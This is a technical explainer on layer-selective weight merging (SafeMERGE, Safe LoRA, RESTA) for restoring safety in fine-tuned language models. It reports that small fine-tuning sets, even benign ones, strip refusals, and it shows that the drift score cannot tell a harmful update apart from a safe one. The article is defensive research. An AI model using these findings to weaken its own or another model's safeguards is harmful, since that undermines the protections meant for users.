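# Merging safety-aligned weights into selected layers of a fine-tuned model

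## How fine-tuning weakens safety and what a layer-selective merge does

Layer-selective merging is a way to repair language models that have lost some of their safety training. Further training on a task such as school mathematics or medical questions can make a model comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The merge keeps most of the new training and mixes in weights from a safer version of the model only in the layers that seem to have drifted. The main example of the method is *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025).

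### Models, modules and LoRA

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, several billion numbers arranged in matrices. Training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which can only continue text. Instruction and safety training then turn it into an aligned model, usually the version that a company releases with "Chat" or "Instruct" in its name. Fine-tuning is any further training, ordinarily on a much smaller dataset. The base, aligned and fine-tuned models all arrange their weights in the same way, so anyone who has the weights can subtract one model from another, or average them, entry by entry, and every repair described here relies on this.

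The matrices are arranged in a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, has 32. Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and three feed-forward, or MLP, matrices. Each of these matrices is called a module. Papers in this area often write "layer" when they mean a single module. SafeMERGE selects individual modules to merge, so "layer-selective" is a slightly loose name for it.

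Most of the repairs work on models fine-tuned with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced because retraining every weight of a very large model costs too much. LoRA freezes the aligned weights W of a module and trains an addition to them, ΔW, stored as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = AB, where A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns.

Here d × k is the shape of the original matrix and r, the rank, is a small number that the developer picks. The module then computes with W + γAB, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For example, the query and value matrices in Llama-2-7B are 4096 by 4096, so each holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B each hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers per matrix, 256 times fewer. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023)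 uses the same sizes as its illustration. The reduction over a whole model is larger still, because developers usually adapt only some modules. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B means training about 4.2 million numbers across 64 modules, out of some seven billion.

The low rank also limits what an update can do. For any input, a rank-8 update changes the module's output only within a fixed eight-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space, so it makes sense to consider an update's direction as well as its size. Because W stays frozen, the update remains separate from it. Deleting the update restores the aligned model exactly, and shrinking, rotating or blending it takes no retraining.

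### Harmless data can erode refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The paper tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect on both models. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less. This last finding calls for a way to repair the model, because a filter on training data would not catch a dataset like Alpaca. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting of the earlier safety training and a built-in tension between being helpful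 and being harmless, but did not decide between them.

Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken safety severely. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 benign examples. The share of harmful answers rose from close to 0% to as high as 85.7%, the worst case across several models, datasets and alignment settings. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions used as a control, fell by only about 10%. The researchers had aligned at least some of the models themselves, and these may have had less thorough safety training than a commercial release. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the early loss of safety, but this protection weakened as the fine-tuning set grew.

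Researchers disagree about how much the choice of benign data matters. According to the summary in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety degrades after fine-tuning on benign examples that resemble harmful data, either in the model's internal representations or in the gradients they produce. Guo and colleagues picked examples with high gradient conflict, with low gradient conflict, and at random, and all three subsets damaged safety to a comparable degree. The two results are compatible if the suspicious examples are enough to cause the damage but not necessary for it, which is how Guo and colleagues interpret their data. Cleaning the training set may therefore not prevent the loss of safety, which makes repair after training more attractive.

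The damage also varies widely with the task and the model. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on four harmless tasks and tested it on the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of them harmfully. The rate of harmful answers rose to 0.83% after training on tool use, 2.25% after code, 4.25% after reasoning, and 30.06% after patient–doctor dialogues. Gemma-2-2B became slightly safer on the same test after training on the reasoning data.

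Guo and colleagues also found evidence that a repair can work. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. Neither should have helped much if the model had lost the ability to recognise a harmful request. The researchers' explanation is that the model still recognises such requests, but the link from that recognition to its output is broken.

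### Merging two sets of weights

The simplest merge is a weighted average. For aligned weights θ_aligned, fine-tuned weights θ_tuned and a number λ between 0 and 1,

θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_aligned + λ·θ_tuned.

If a weight is 0.30 in the aligned model and 0.50 in the fine-tuned one, merging with λ = 0.5 sets it to 0.40. Averaging the weights of two neural networks often produces a working network when the two share part of their training history, as a model and its fine-tuned version do. It is not obvious why this works, since a network's outputs are not linear in its weights.

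With LoRA, the fine-tuned module is W + ΔW, where ΔW includes the scaling factor, so the average simplifies to (1 − λ)W + λ(W + ΔW) = W + λΔW. Merging a LoRA model back into its own aligned parent therefore multiplies every module's update by the same constant λ, which shrinks the update without changing its direction.

The first whole-model repair, RESTA, instead subtracts a harmful update. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) proposed it in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* They fine-tuned a copy of the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the corrupted copy's weights from the aligned weights to get what they call a safety vector. Adding this vector to a model fine-tuned on an ordinary task pushes it away from the corrupted copy. They model task training as adding a useful task shift and subtracting λ times the safety vector (this λ measures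 damage and is unrelated to the merging weight above). Adding back γ times the vector leaves a deficit of λ − γ. Ideally γ would equal λ, but λ is unknown in advance, so they fixed γ at 0.5 throughout. They used a corrupted copy rather than the base model because the difference between aligned and base weights mixes safety with everything else that instruction training teaches.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on instruction following in Chinese, Hindi and English, and on code and mathematics. One variant first zeroes a random 30% of the task update and scales up the rest. With this variant, the LoRA models' average share of harmful answers on three existing benchmarks fell from 18.6% to 5.1%. Task performance fell by 2.41% on average. On the researchers' own, harder set of questions, the rate of harmful answers fell from 33.6% to 12.2%, still far above the original chat model's 2.2%.

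In a 2025 *Findings of EMNLP* paper, Farn and colleagues dropped the harmful copy and averaged the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The method needs no safety data or second round of training. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best task score on held-out data, without considering safety. On the medical task, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct's safety had declined most, the AdvBench rate dropped from 30.06% to 0.32%. The task score, which measures similarity to reference answers, went from 0.5711 to 0.5738.

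### Why repair only some modules

Both methods treat the whole model alike, so they may dilute what it learned in fine-tuning along with the damage to its safety. Djuhera and colleagues report the clearest case. Llama-2-7B-Chat correctly answered 55.2% of the questions in PubMedQA, a biomedical test, before fine-tuning and 72.6% after. Applying RESTA lowered the score to 57.1%, erasing nearly all of the gain. Their version of the merge with the chat model scored 64.5%, keeping about half of it.

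These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and the baselines differ from the originals. Djuhera and colleagues had to replicate RESTA with other harmful data. They write the merge of Farn and colleagues as the fine-tuned weights plus a multiple of the aligned weights, rather than an average, and they settled on a multiple of 0.5, whereas Farn and colleagues tuned λ for each task. The original results show little dilution. Across the twelve combinations of model and task that Farn and colleagues tried, the averaged model outscored the fine-tuned model in nine and lost at most 0.003 on the similarity score in the other three. PubMedQA may be a harder test of a merge, because Llama-2 gains so much from training on it that there is more to lose.

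Dilution therefore noticeably reduces task performance in some settings and barely affects it in others. A single λ can't avoid this loss where it occurs, because it shrinks useful changes in some modules along with harmful changes in others. If the safety damage is confined to some modules, repairing only those should preserve more of the task performance.

SafeMERGE multiplies each module's LoRA update by a matrix built from the difference between the aligned and base weights, which is used as a proxy for safety. It scores the module by how closely the update keeps its original direction after this multiplication. In modules that score below a chosen threshold, it blends the task update with the update from a safety adapter, a LoRA model trained on refusals of harmful requests. It leaves all other modules unchanged.

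Blending in a second update can change the direction of a module's update, which averaging with the aligned model can't do.

### Tests and judges

Evaluations of these repairs need to measure both safety and task performance. The safety tests are lists of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues built HexPhi (they write HEx-PHI) from the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Lyu and colleagues (2024) compiled DirectHarm for a study of how to keep models safe through fine-tuning. Both tests put the harmful request to the model directly. Neither Farn and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get it past the model's refusals, so a low rate of harmful responses in their results is weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

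GSM8K and PubMedQA measure task performance. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and an answer counts only if the final result matches exactly. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, and the score is the share that the model classifies correctly.

Researchers can't read hundreds of answers per model by hand at every setting, so they use a judge model, a second language model that reads each request with its answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. The harmfulness rate is the share labeled unsafe. In SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, and saw consistent trends when they repeated the scoring with Google's ShieldGemma-9B. Farn and colleagues used another classifier, WildGuard, and warn that it can misjudge subtle requests and does not measure how severe a harmful answer is. Qi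 and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only answers graded 5 as harmful.

Harmfulness rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the requests are identical. The papers also generate replies differently. Farn and colleagues took the model's most probable answer on the safety tests, while Djuhera and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which adds randomness to the replies. Comparing a model before and after a repair within one paper is more reliable. Even then, the harmfulness rate doesn't count refusals of harmless requests as failures, so a model that refused every request would score zero.

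## The weight difference used to stand for safety

SafeMERGE has to identify the modules whose updates have weakened the model's refusals, but a weight matrix doesn't show on its own whether it is responsible for refusals. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed using the difference between aligned and base weights as a stand-in for safety in an earlier repair method, *Safe LoRA*, and Djuhera and colleagues adopted the same definition.

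### Subtracting the base model

For each module,

V = W_aligned − W_base.

If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.26 in the aligned chat model, the matching entry of V is 0.06. Every module has its own V. Computing it requires one subtraction per weight and no training or safety data, but the developer must have released both models.

Hsu and colleagues assume that the space of possible weights is regular enough for this subtraction to extract a "safety-related vector", citing earlier work that edits a model's abilities by adding and subtracting weight differences. They treat the subspace that V spans as representing safety, and hypothesise that LoRA updates erode safety because they depart from this subspace. They support this indirectly, by showing that a repair built on the assumption works.

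The assumption would have a weak point even if V contained only safety training, because a subspace that contains an update also contains its opposite. The update −V lies in the same subspace as V, but adding it to the aligned weights gives back the base weights and undoes the safety training completely. Ordinary fine-tuning won't produce exactly −V, but an update could move partly in that direction and still look well aligned with the safety subspace.

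### What V contains besides refusal training

V includes everything that changed between the base release and the aligned release. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it is the product of both instruction tuning and safety alignment.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much else changes by testing the base and aligned versions of five models on GSM8K and on the harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer to a harmful request from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and the table shows the averages.

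| Model | GSM8K accuracy, base → aligned | Harmfulness score, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5% → 20% | 4.27 → 1.74 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 3% → 13% | 4.13 → 2.80 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 21% → 47% | 3.27 → 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 44% → 61% | 2.53 → 1.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 69% → 74% | 1.90 → 1.30 |

Every aligned model is both safer and better at school mathematics than its base, so each V includes some change that raises mathematics scores. Part of the gain may be a matter of form, since GSM8K counts only the final answer and a base model may not set one out clearly. Qwen-2.5 7B is an awkward case. Its base model already scores 1.90, so on this test the aligned model's safety changed relatively little, and V presumably consists largely of other things. (A base model can also score low by rambling instead of refusing.)

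Base models' lack of instruction-following is a known problem when they serve as the "unsafe" side of a comparison. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures the downsides of safety training in different languages, rejects base models because they often fail to produce coherent dialogue. It instead uses a copy of the aligned model with its refusals removed, made by estimating a single refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts and projecting it out of the weight matrices. (The refusal direction is in the model's activations, the signals that pass between layers, so it is different from V.) Subtracting this copy from the aligned model would give a difference that contains far less instruction-following than V does.

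Post-training also changes a model in ways that have little to do with refusals or following instructions, and some of these changes may reduce safety. *aiXamine* (2026) finds that models with the same base architecture but different post-training differ sharply in safety and usefulness, often more than models from unrelated developers do. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers 32 models from 13 families and concludes that post-training and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may systematically degrade safety. Where that has happened, V includes changes that work against refusals, so an update's resemblance to V is not evidence that the update is safe.

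In some cases V may contain hardly any refusal training. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) uses Zephyr-7B as a test model because its developers tuned it to follow users' intent without explicit safety training. Djuhera and colleagues make a similar point about Mistral-7B-Instruct, and criticise the averaging repair of Farn and colleagues for assuming that instruct models are safe. The same objection applies to their V, which they also build from an instruct model. Their experiments reduce the problem by using Llama and Qwen models, which refuse most harmful requests, but safety varies even among these. On DirectHarm, the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat has a harmfulness rate of 5.0% and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct 18.2%. Hsu and colleagues say that V is less effective for Llama-3 than for Llama-2 because Llama-3's alignment is weaker.

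### Testing other reference models

If the extra contents of V mattered much, a cleaner reference model should give different results. Hsu and colleagues tried one on Llama-2. They fine-tuned the chat model on a few harmful samples until it lost its safeguards, then subtracted this corrupted copy, instead of the base model, from the chat model. Bhardwaj and colleagues built RESTA's safety vector the same way.

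Hsu and colleagues then trained LoRA updates on purely harmful data and repaired them with each version of V. They scored the repaired models on the harmful requests of Qi and colleagues, using the same GPT-4 scale of 1 to 5. The two models scored almost the same, both near the safe end. Hsu and colleagues concluded that the released base and chat models are good enough and made that pair the default.

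This is weak evidence about which modules each V would select. Hsu and colleagues probably repaired every LoRA module without a threshold in this comparison, as they did in their main experiment on purely harmful data. If so, the comparison could not show whether the two versions select different modules.

The scores also make it hard to detect a difference between the matrices. In the main experiment, the original Llama-2 chat model scored 1.058 for harmfulness, the fine-tuned model 4.66 and the repaired model 1.055. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, the repaired model scored 6.34 and the original 6.31. A repair that nearly deleted the harmful update would produce this pattern, because deleting a LoRA update restores the aligned model. Two very different matrices could both nearly delete the update. A random matrix might too, but the comparison did not include one as a control.

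Djuhera and colleagues ran their own check on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct while using Safe LoRA as a baseline. They constructed the safety subspace once with the base model and once with a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the modules selected for repair were the same both times. They attribute the differences mainly to the scale of the scores, which a different threshold could compensate for. They give no counts, so "most" could mean 30 or 55 of Qwen-2's 56 adapted modules.

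This check does concern selection, but simple arithmetic might explain the agreement. Djuhera and colleagues do not spell out which side of the subtraction the safety-tuned model replaced. Suppose it replaced the instruct model, and that they made it by adding a LoRA update ΔW_s to that instruct model, as they did for their safety adapters. The new difference is then

V′ = (W_aligned + ΔW_s) − W_base = V + ΔW_s.

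V contains all of Qwen's post-training, while ΔW_s comes from a short run on 500 examples. If ΔW_s is small compared with V, then V′ is almost equal to V and will select nearly the same modules, whether or not either matrix has much to do with safety.

The change in behaviour, however, was large. In the safety-tuning experiments, 500 examples cut Qwen-2's harmfulness rate on DirectHarm from 18.2% to 6.8%. If the selection tracked safety closely, a shift that large might be expected to change it. The agreement suggests that the method is stable, but it may be stable because it is insensitive to the safety differences it is supposed to detect.

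In the same passage, Djuhera and colleagues first say that instruct and chat models are aligned well enough to capture harmful directions, then say that an off-the-shelf instruct model "is not sufficient" and that this also applies to SafeMERGE. These claims are hard to reconcile. The second may refer to instruct models with weak safety training, such as Mistral's, or to the source of safe weights for the merge, where they argue elsewhere for a model tuned specifically on refusals. Either way, they still build V from the base and instruct releases in their main experiments.

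A more informative test would include a reference that should not represent safety, such as Zephyr-7B's weights minus those of its base model, or a random matrix of the same size. If those references yielded the same modules as V, the selection could not depend on safety training.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Ponkshe and colleagues did use random controls, though to test more broadly whether any set of directions in weight space belongs specifically to safety. For each module of the five models in the table above, they applied singular value decomposition to V. This breaks the matrix into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The ranking is necessary because, if the columns of a 4096 by 4096 difference are linearly independent, they span the whole space and every possible update lies inside it. They therefore defined the safety subspace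 as the top k directions and varied k from 1% to 99% of the total. LSSF, a later repair, also uses matrix decomposition to look for a low-rank safety subspace.

They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful question–answer pairs. They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, added it back to the aligned model, and measured GSM8K accuracy or harmfulness. For comparison, they did the same with k directions drawn at random from V's list, and with the top k directions of a random matrix.

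The subspace kept a share of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) that grew linearly with k. The random subspaces kept the same share, and it did not depend on whether the update came from mathematics or from harmful data. The harmful updates were therefore no further outside V's leading directions than the useful ones, which is a problem for any method that treats departure from V as a sign of harm.

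The second finding concerns behaviour. These are the results for Llama-2 7B when k is half of all directions:

| Part of the update kept | GSM8K accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness score after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top half of V's directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of V's directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Top half of a random matrix's directions | 25% | 2.15 |
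| All of it | 30% | 3.41 |

Restricting a harmful update to V's strongest directions left the model more harmful than restricting it to random directions. Safe LoRA relies on the opposite assumption, that the part of an update along V is the safe part. The result fits the point about signs, because a harmful update can undo safety training by moving the weights back along the directions in which that training moved them.

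V seems to have some particular connection with safety in some models, even though its directions also serve other purposes. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that V's strongest directions amplify useful and harmful changes alike, and so mark where a model is generally sensitive to change. In Llama-2 7B, however, the strongest directions made much more difference to harm than to mathematics. The top half of V's directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, against 21% to 25% for random halves, and about 60% of the gain in mathematics, against 50%. The two smaller Qwen models show a similar gap. In Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 7B, the two effects are too close to distinguish using accuracies rounded to whole percentages.

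Another of their experiments gives a reason not to overinterpret this gap. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed V's strongest directions from the resulting update. If those directions mattered especially for harm, removing them should have reduced harmfulness faster than removing random ones. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases, and accuracy fell faster when they removed V's directions.

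Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the leading directions of each pair of updates overlap, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4096-dimensional space would score 8/4096, or about 0.002. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment difference and the harmful update should share it, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the alignment difference and the harmful update were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the comparisons they highlight, the closest pair was the harmful update and the mathematics update. This may be partly because both updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training recipe, whereas the developers produced the alignment difference with their own, much longer training.

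A parallel set of tests used a difference meant to contain only safety. It came from fine-tuning the base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of question–answer pairs labelled for harm, and subtracting the base weights. The conclusions were the same, but this test is weaker because a difference that adds little safety can't show much about where safety lies. The tuning lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat model scores 1.74. A further check on Llama-3.2 1B with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also gave matching results.

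Ponkshe and colleagues make a good case that no linear subspace contains safety and nothing else. They limit the claim to linear subspaces of open-weight models, and their updates came from full fine-tuning, not LoRA. SafeMERGE does not need such a subspace. It needs low scores to fall on the modules whose repair restores refusals, and V could be useful for that even if it also contains much that is unrelated to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not score or merge individual modules. Their nearest experiment applied the projections to one layer at a time, in ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and found no layer where V's directions cleanly separated safety from mathematics. That makes it less likely that V is a reliable guide in a few layers and a poor one in the rest.

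### Safety updates that avoid the model's main directions

Other work seems to point the opposite way. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained instruct models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. Both methods greatly reduced successful jailbreaks, but full training harmed the models far more in other ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.48% to 9.34% after full training but only to 53.49% after LoRA. After full training, the models also often refused harmless requests.

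Their explanation is geometrical. For each module, they took the eight leading input directions of the safety update and the eight of the original weights, and computed the cosine between each direction in one set and each in the other. The largest of these 64 cosines measures how much the update interferes with what the module already does. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full training. LoRA's updates were larger than those of full training in most layers, so smaller changes don't explain the difference.

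A value below 0.1 means that the LoRA update avoids the model's main directions roughly as well as a random update would. Two random directions in a 4096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, so the largest of 64 such values would be around 0.04. Mou and colleagues report the highest values across a model's modules, and chance alone would make those somewhat higher. Chance doesn't explain everything, though, because LoRA updates trained on finance and on code had higher similarities and did more damage to general performance. The similarity also rises sharply if the analysis uses more directions than the update's rank.

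The results of Mou and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues can both hold, because Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the model's original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with one another and with V. Suppose the original weights act mainly along one axis, and training on refusals and training on mathematics both change the model along a second, perpendicular axis. The safety update is then orthogonal to the original weights, as Mou and colleagues found, but it overlaps completely with the mathematics update, so nothing along the second axis is specific to safety.

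The training also differs. The near-orthogonal updates come from LoRA runs on refusals only, applied to instruction-trained models, while V comes from a developer's entire post-training. That makes V closer to the full-training case, where Mou and colleagues found much more interference. Their LoRA result gives some reason to expect that the safety adapter SafeMERGE blends into flagged modules will do little harm to general ability, but it doesn't support using V to choose those modules.

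## The similarity score that flags a module

V reflects both refusal training and everything else a developer changes after pretraining. A selection rule based on V could still find the right modules, depending on how it compares an update with V. SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's comparison, which gives each module a drift score ρ.

### From a projector to a score

Hsu and colleagues start from orthogonal projection, a standard operation in linear algebra. For each module they define

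Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. Each column of ΔW holds the change in the module's output that one input coordinate produces. Multiplying by Ĉ keeps the part of each column that some combination of V's columns can produce, and discards the rest. Like every orthogonal projection, Ĉ never lengthens a column, and applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once.

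Hsu and colleagues reason that LoRA searches for task solutions among low-rank matrices, so projecting the result should give an update that is both a low-rank solution and safe. Multiplying by Ĉ keeps the update low-rank and puts it inside the subspace. But the projected update may no longer solve the task, so they usually project only some of the modules.

Computing the inverse is slow. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, building Ĉ took 2.17 seconds. Hsu and colleagues therefore replace it with

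C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Building C took 0.0086 seconds, about 250 times less, and their main experiments use it. Djuhera and colleagues adopt C directly and do not discuss Ĉ.

The score compares the update before and after the multiplication:

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW) = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖CΔW‖).

The inner product ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results, so ρ is the cosine between two matrices written as lists of numbers. A module is flagged when ρ < τ. Safe LoRA then replaces ΔW with CΔW, while SafeMERGE blends ΔW with the safety adapter's update. Hsu and colleagues also allow a variant that has no threshold and repairs the K modules with the lowest scores.

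The introduction to SafeMERGE describes this as a comparison of "layer activations" with their projection, but the formulas contain only weights, so computing ρ requires no prompts or other data.

### Size and sign drop out

The four properties here follow from these formulas by algebra. Djuhera and colleagues point out one of them, that the score does not depend on the update's size. Neither paper states the other three.

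The first is that the norm of V cancels. Dividing VVᵀΔW by a positive number changes its length and leaves its direction alone, so

ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW).

Multiplying V by a positive constant leaves every score unchanged, so the score doesn't reflect how much the developer's post-training changed a module. A module that post-training barely changed can get the same score as one it changed heavily.

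A new V that differed from the old one only in size would give identical scores and need no new threshold. So if a different reference model mainly changes the scale of the scores, as Djuhera and colleagues say of their check on Qwen-2, the relative strengths of V's directions must have changed.

The size of the update also cancels out of the score. Djuhera and colleagues want this because fine-tuning can change weights a lot without making a model less safe. The drawback is that a module can fall below the threshold even when its update is too small to affect the model's behaviour, while a module with a large, harmful update can stay above it.

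The second property is that ρ is never negative. Moving V from one side of the inner product to the other gives

⟨ΔW, VVᵀΔW⟩ = ‖VᵀΔW‖²,

which is a sum of squares. Replacing ΔW with −ΔW changes neither this quantity nor the norms in the denominator. An update that repeats part of the safety training therefore gets exactly the same score as one that undoes it by the same amount. Djuhera and colleagues say that their method merges modules only when the updates become sufficiently "orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". No update can register as opposed under this formula, not even one that moves the weights back towards the base model.

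Flipping the sign of an update is one of many changes that leave the score the same. C multiplies the update from the left, so it acts only on the module's outputs. If Q is any rotation of the inputs, ΔWQ has the same score as ΔW, because the rotation preserves all three norms in the formula. (A change of sign is the special case Q = −I, where I is the identity matrix.) The two updates change the output along the same directions and by the same overall amounts, but in response to different inputs. Whether a model refuses depends on the request it receives, so a safety score should take the inputs into account.

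*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a later method for repairing LoRA updates, builds one projector from V's main output directions and another from V's main input directions, because a weight matrix maps the input space to the output space. This accounts for inputs but still not for signs.

### When the exact projector does nothing

The third property concerns Ĉ. Suppose V is square and of full rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Then V has an inverse, and

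V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

When V spans the whole output space, the exact projector is the identity. It returns every update unchanged, so every module scores 1 and no threshold up to 1 flags any of them.

Hsu and colleagues assume square weight matrices in their rationale. Llama-2's query and value matrices are square, but the value matrices in Llama-3-8B are 1024 by 4096 because groups of attention heads share them, so VᵀV has no inverse. Using the pseudoinverse instead, as is usual, again gives the identity matrix whenever the 1024 rows are linearly independent.

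The difference between two separately released sets of weights would normally have full rank, since nothing makes its columns exactly linearly dependent. The exact projector should then have no effect on a harmful update, but in the experiment it had a large effect. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, and on Alpaca, then compared repairs with the two matrices. Lower harmfulness scores and higher MT-Bench scores are better.

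| Fine-tuning data and measure | No repair | Exact projector Ĉ | Substitute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad, harmfulness | 4.66 | 1.18 | 1.055 |
| PureBad, MT-Bench | 4.54 | 5.96 | 6.34 |
| Alpaca, harmfulness | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Alpaca, MT-Bench | 5.06 | 6.30 | 6.35 |

If Ĉ had been the identity, its column would match the unrepaired one. The matrix that Hsu and colleagues computed must have removed a good part of the update. (In their main Alpaca experiment, the repair with C scored 1.09 and 5.62, so some setting must differ between the two runs.)

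One possible explanation is that V technically has full rank but most of its directions are extremely weak. Forming VᵀV squares the singular values, which measure the strengths of V's perpendicular directions. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so after squaring, a direction with less than roughly 1/4000 of the strength of the strongest one is lost to rounding error, and the computed inverse is unreliable there. This could explain the result only if a large share of V's directions are that weak. The software may instead have computed a pseudoinverse with a cutoff, which deliberately drops weak directions. Hsu and colleagues report neither the rank of V nor how they inverted the matrix, so the success of the exact projector remains unexplained.

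An alignment difference can have low rank if LoRA produced it. Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data with LoRA and found that the number of non-negligible singular values in the update equalled the LoRA rank. A V built from such an update alone would span just a few directions, and projecting onto it would remove nearly all of an unrelated update. The finding doesn't extend to Meta's own post-training of Llama-2.

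The same problem affects *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), which builds its projector from the exact formula using a pseudoinverse and compares each update with its projection. If V had full rank, the difference would be zero in every module. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only V's strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of its energy. Their projectors are therefore orthogonal and exclude the weaker directions. They still call the subspace only a proxy for safety, which may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with other things the model learned.

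If the score used an orthogonal projector P of this kind, ⟨ΔW, PΔW⟩ would equal ‖PΔW‖², so ρ would equal ‖PΔW‖/‖ΔW‖. Then ρ² would be the share of the update's squared norm that lies in the subspace, and a score of 0.7 would mean a share of 49%. Scores computed with C don't have this meaning.

### What the substitute measures

The fourth property is that C is not a projector. Take a module with two inputs and two outputs and

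V = diag(10, 1),

a matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Post-training has changed the first output direction ten times as strongly as the second. The norm of V is √101, or about 10.05, so C = diag(9.95, 0.10). It makes an update along the first direction almost ten times longer and shrinks one along the second to a tenth of its length. A projector would do neither. The exact projector for this V is the identity.

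An update with a single non-zero column, (1, 10), lies almost entirely along the weak direction. Multiplying by VVᵀ = diag(100, 1) turns the column into (100, 10), which lies almost entirely along the strong direction. The inner product of the two columns is 100 + 100 = 200 and their lengths are 10.05 and 100.5, so ρ is 200/1010, or about 0.20. Other columns give the following scores.

| Update column | Share of energy along V's strong direction | ρ |
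|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 1.00 |
| (10, 1) | 99% | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 50% | 0.71 |
| (1, 10) | 1% | 0.20 |
| (−1, −10) | 1% | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0% | 1.00 |

The update (0, 1) has no component along the direction that post-training changed most, and it gets a perfect score. Adding a small component along that direction, which gives (1, 10), lowers the score to 0.20, the lowest possible for this V. The update (−1, −10) gets the same score, as the second property requires.

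The general formula explains this pattern. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of V, and let pᵢ be the share of the update's energy along V's i-th output direction. Then

ρ = Σpᵢσᵢ² / √(Σpᵢσᵢ⁴).

The score ρ is the average of the σ² values divided by their root mean square, with each direction weighted by how much the update uses it. It equals 1/√(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of σ² divided by its mean, under the same weights. So ρ is high when the output directions that the update uses have similar strength in V, whether strong or weak, and low when their strengths differ widely. A score below 0.7 means that c is above 1.02, and one below 0.35 means that c is above 2.68.

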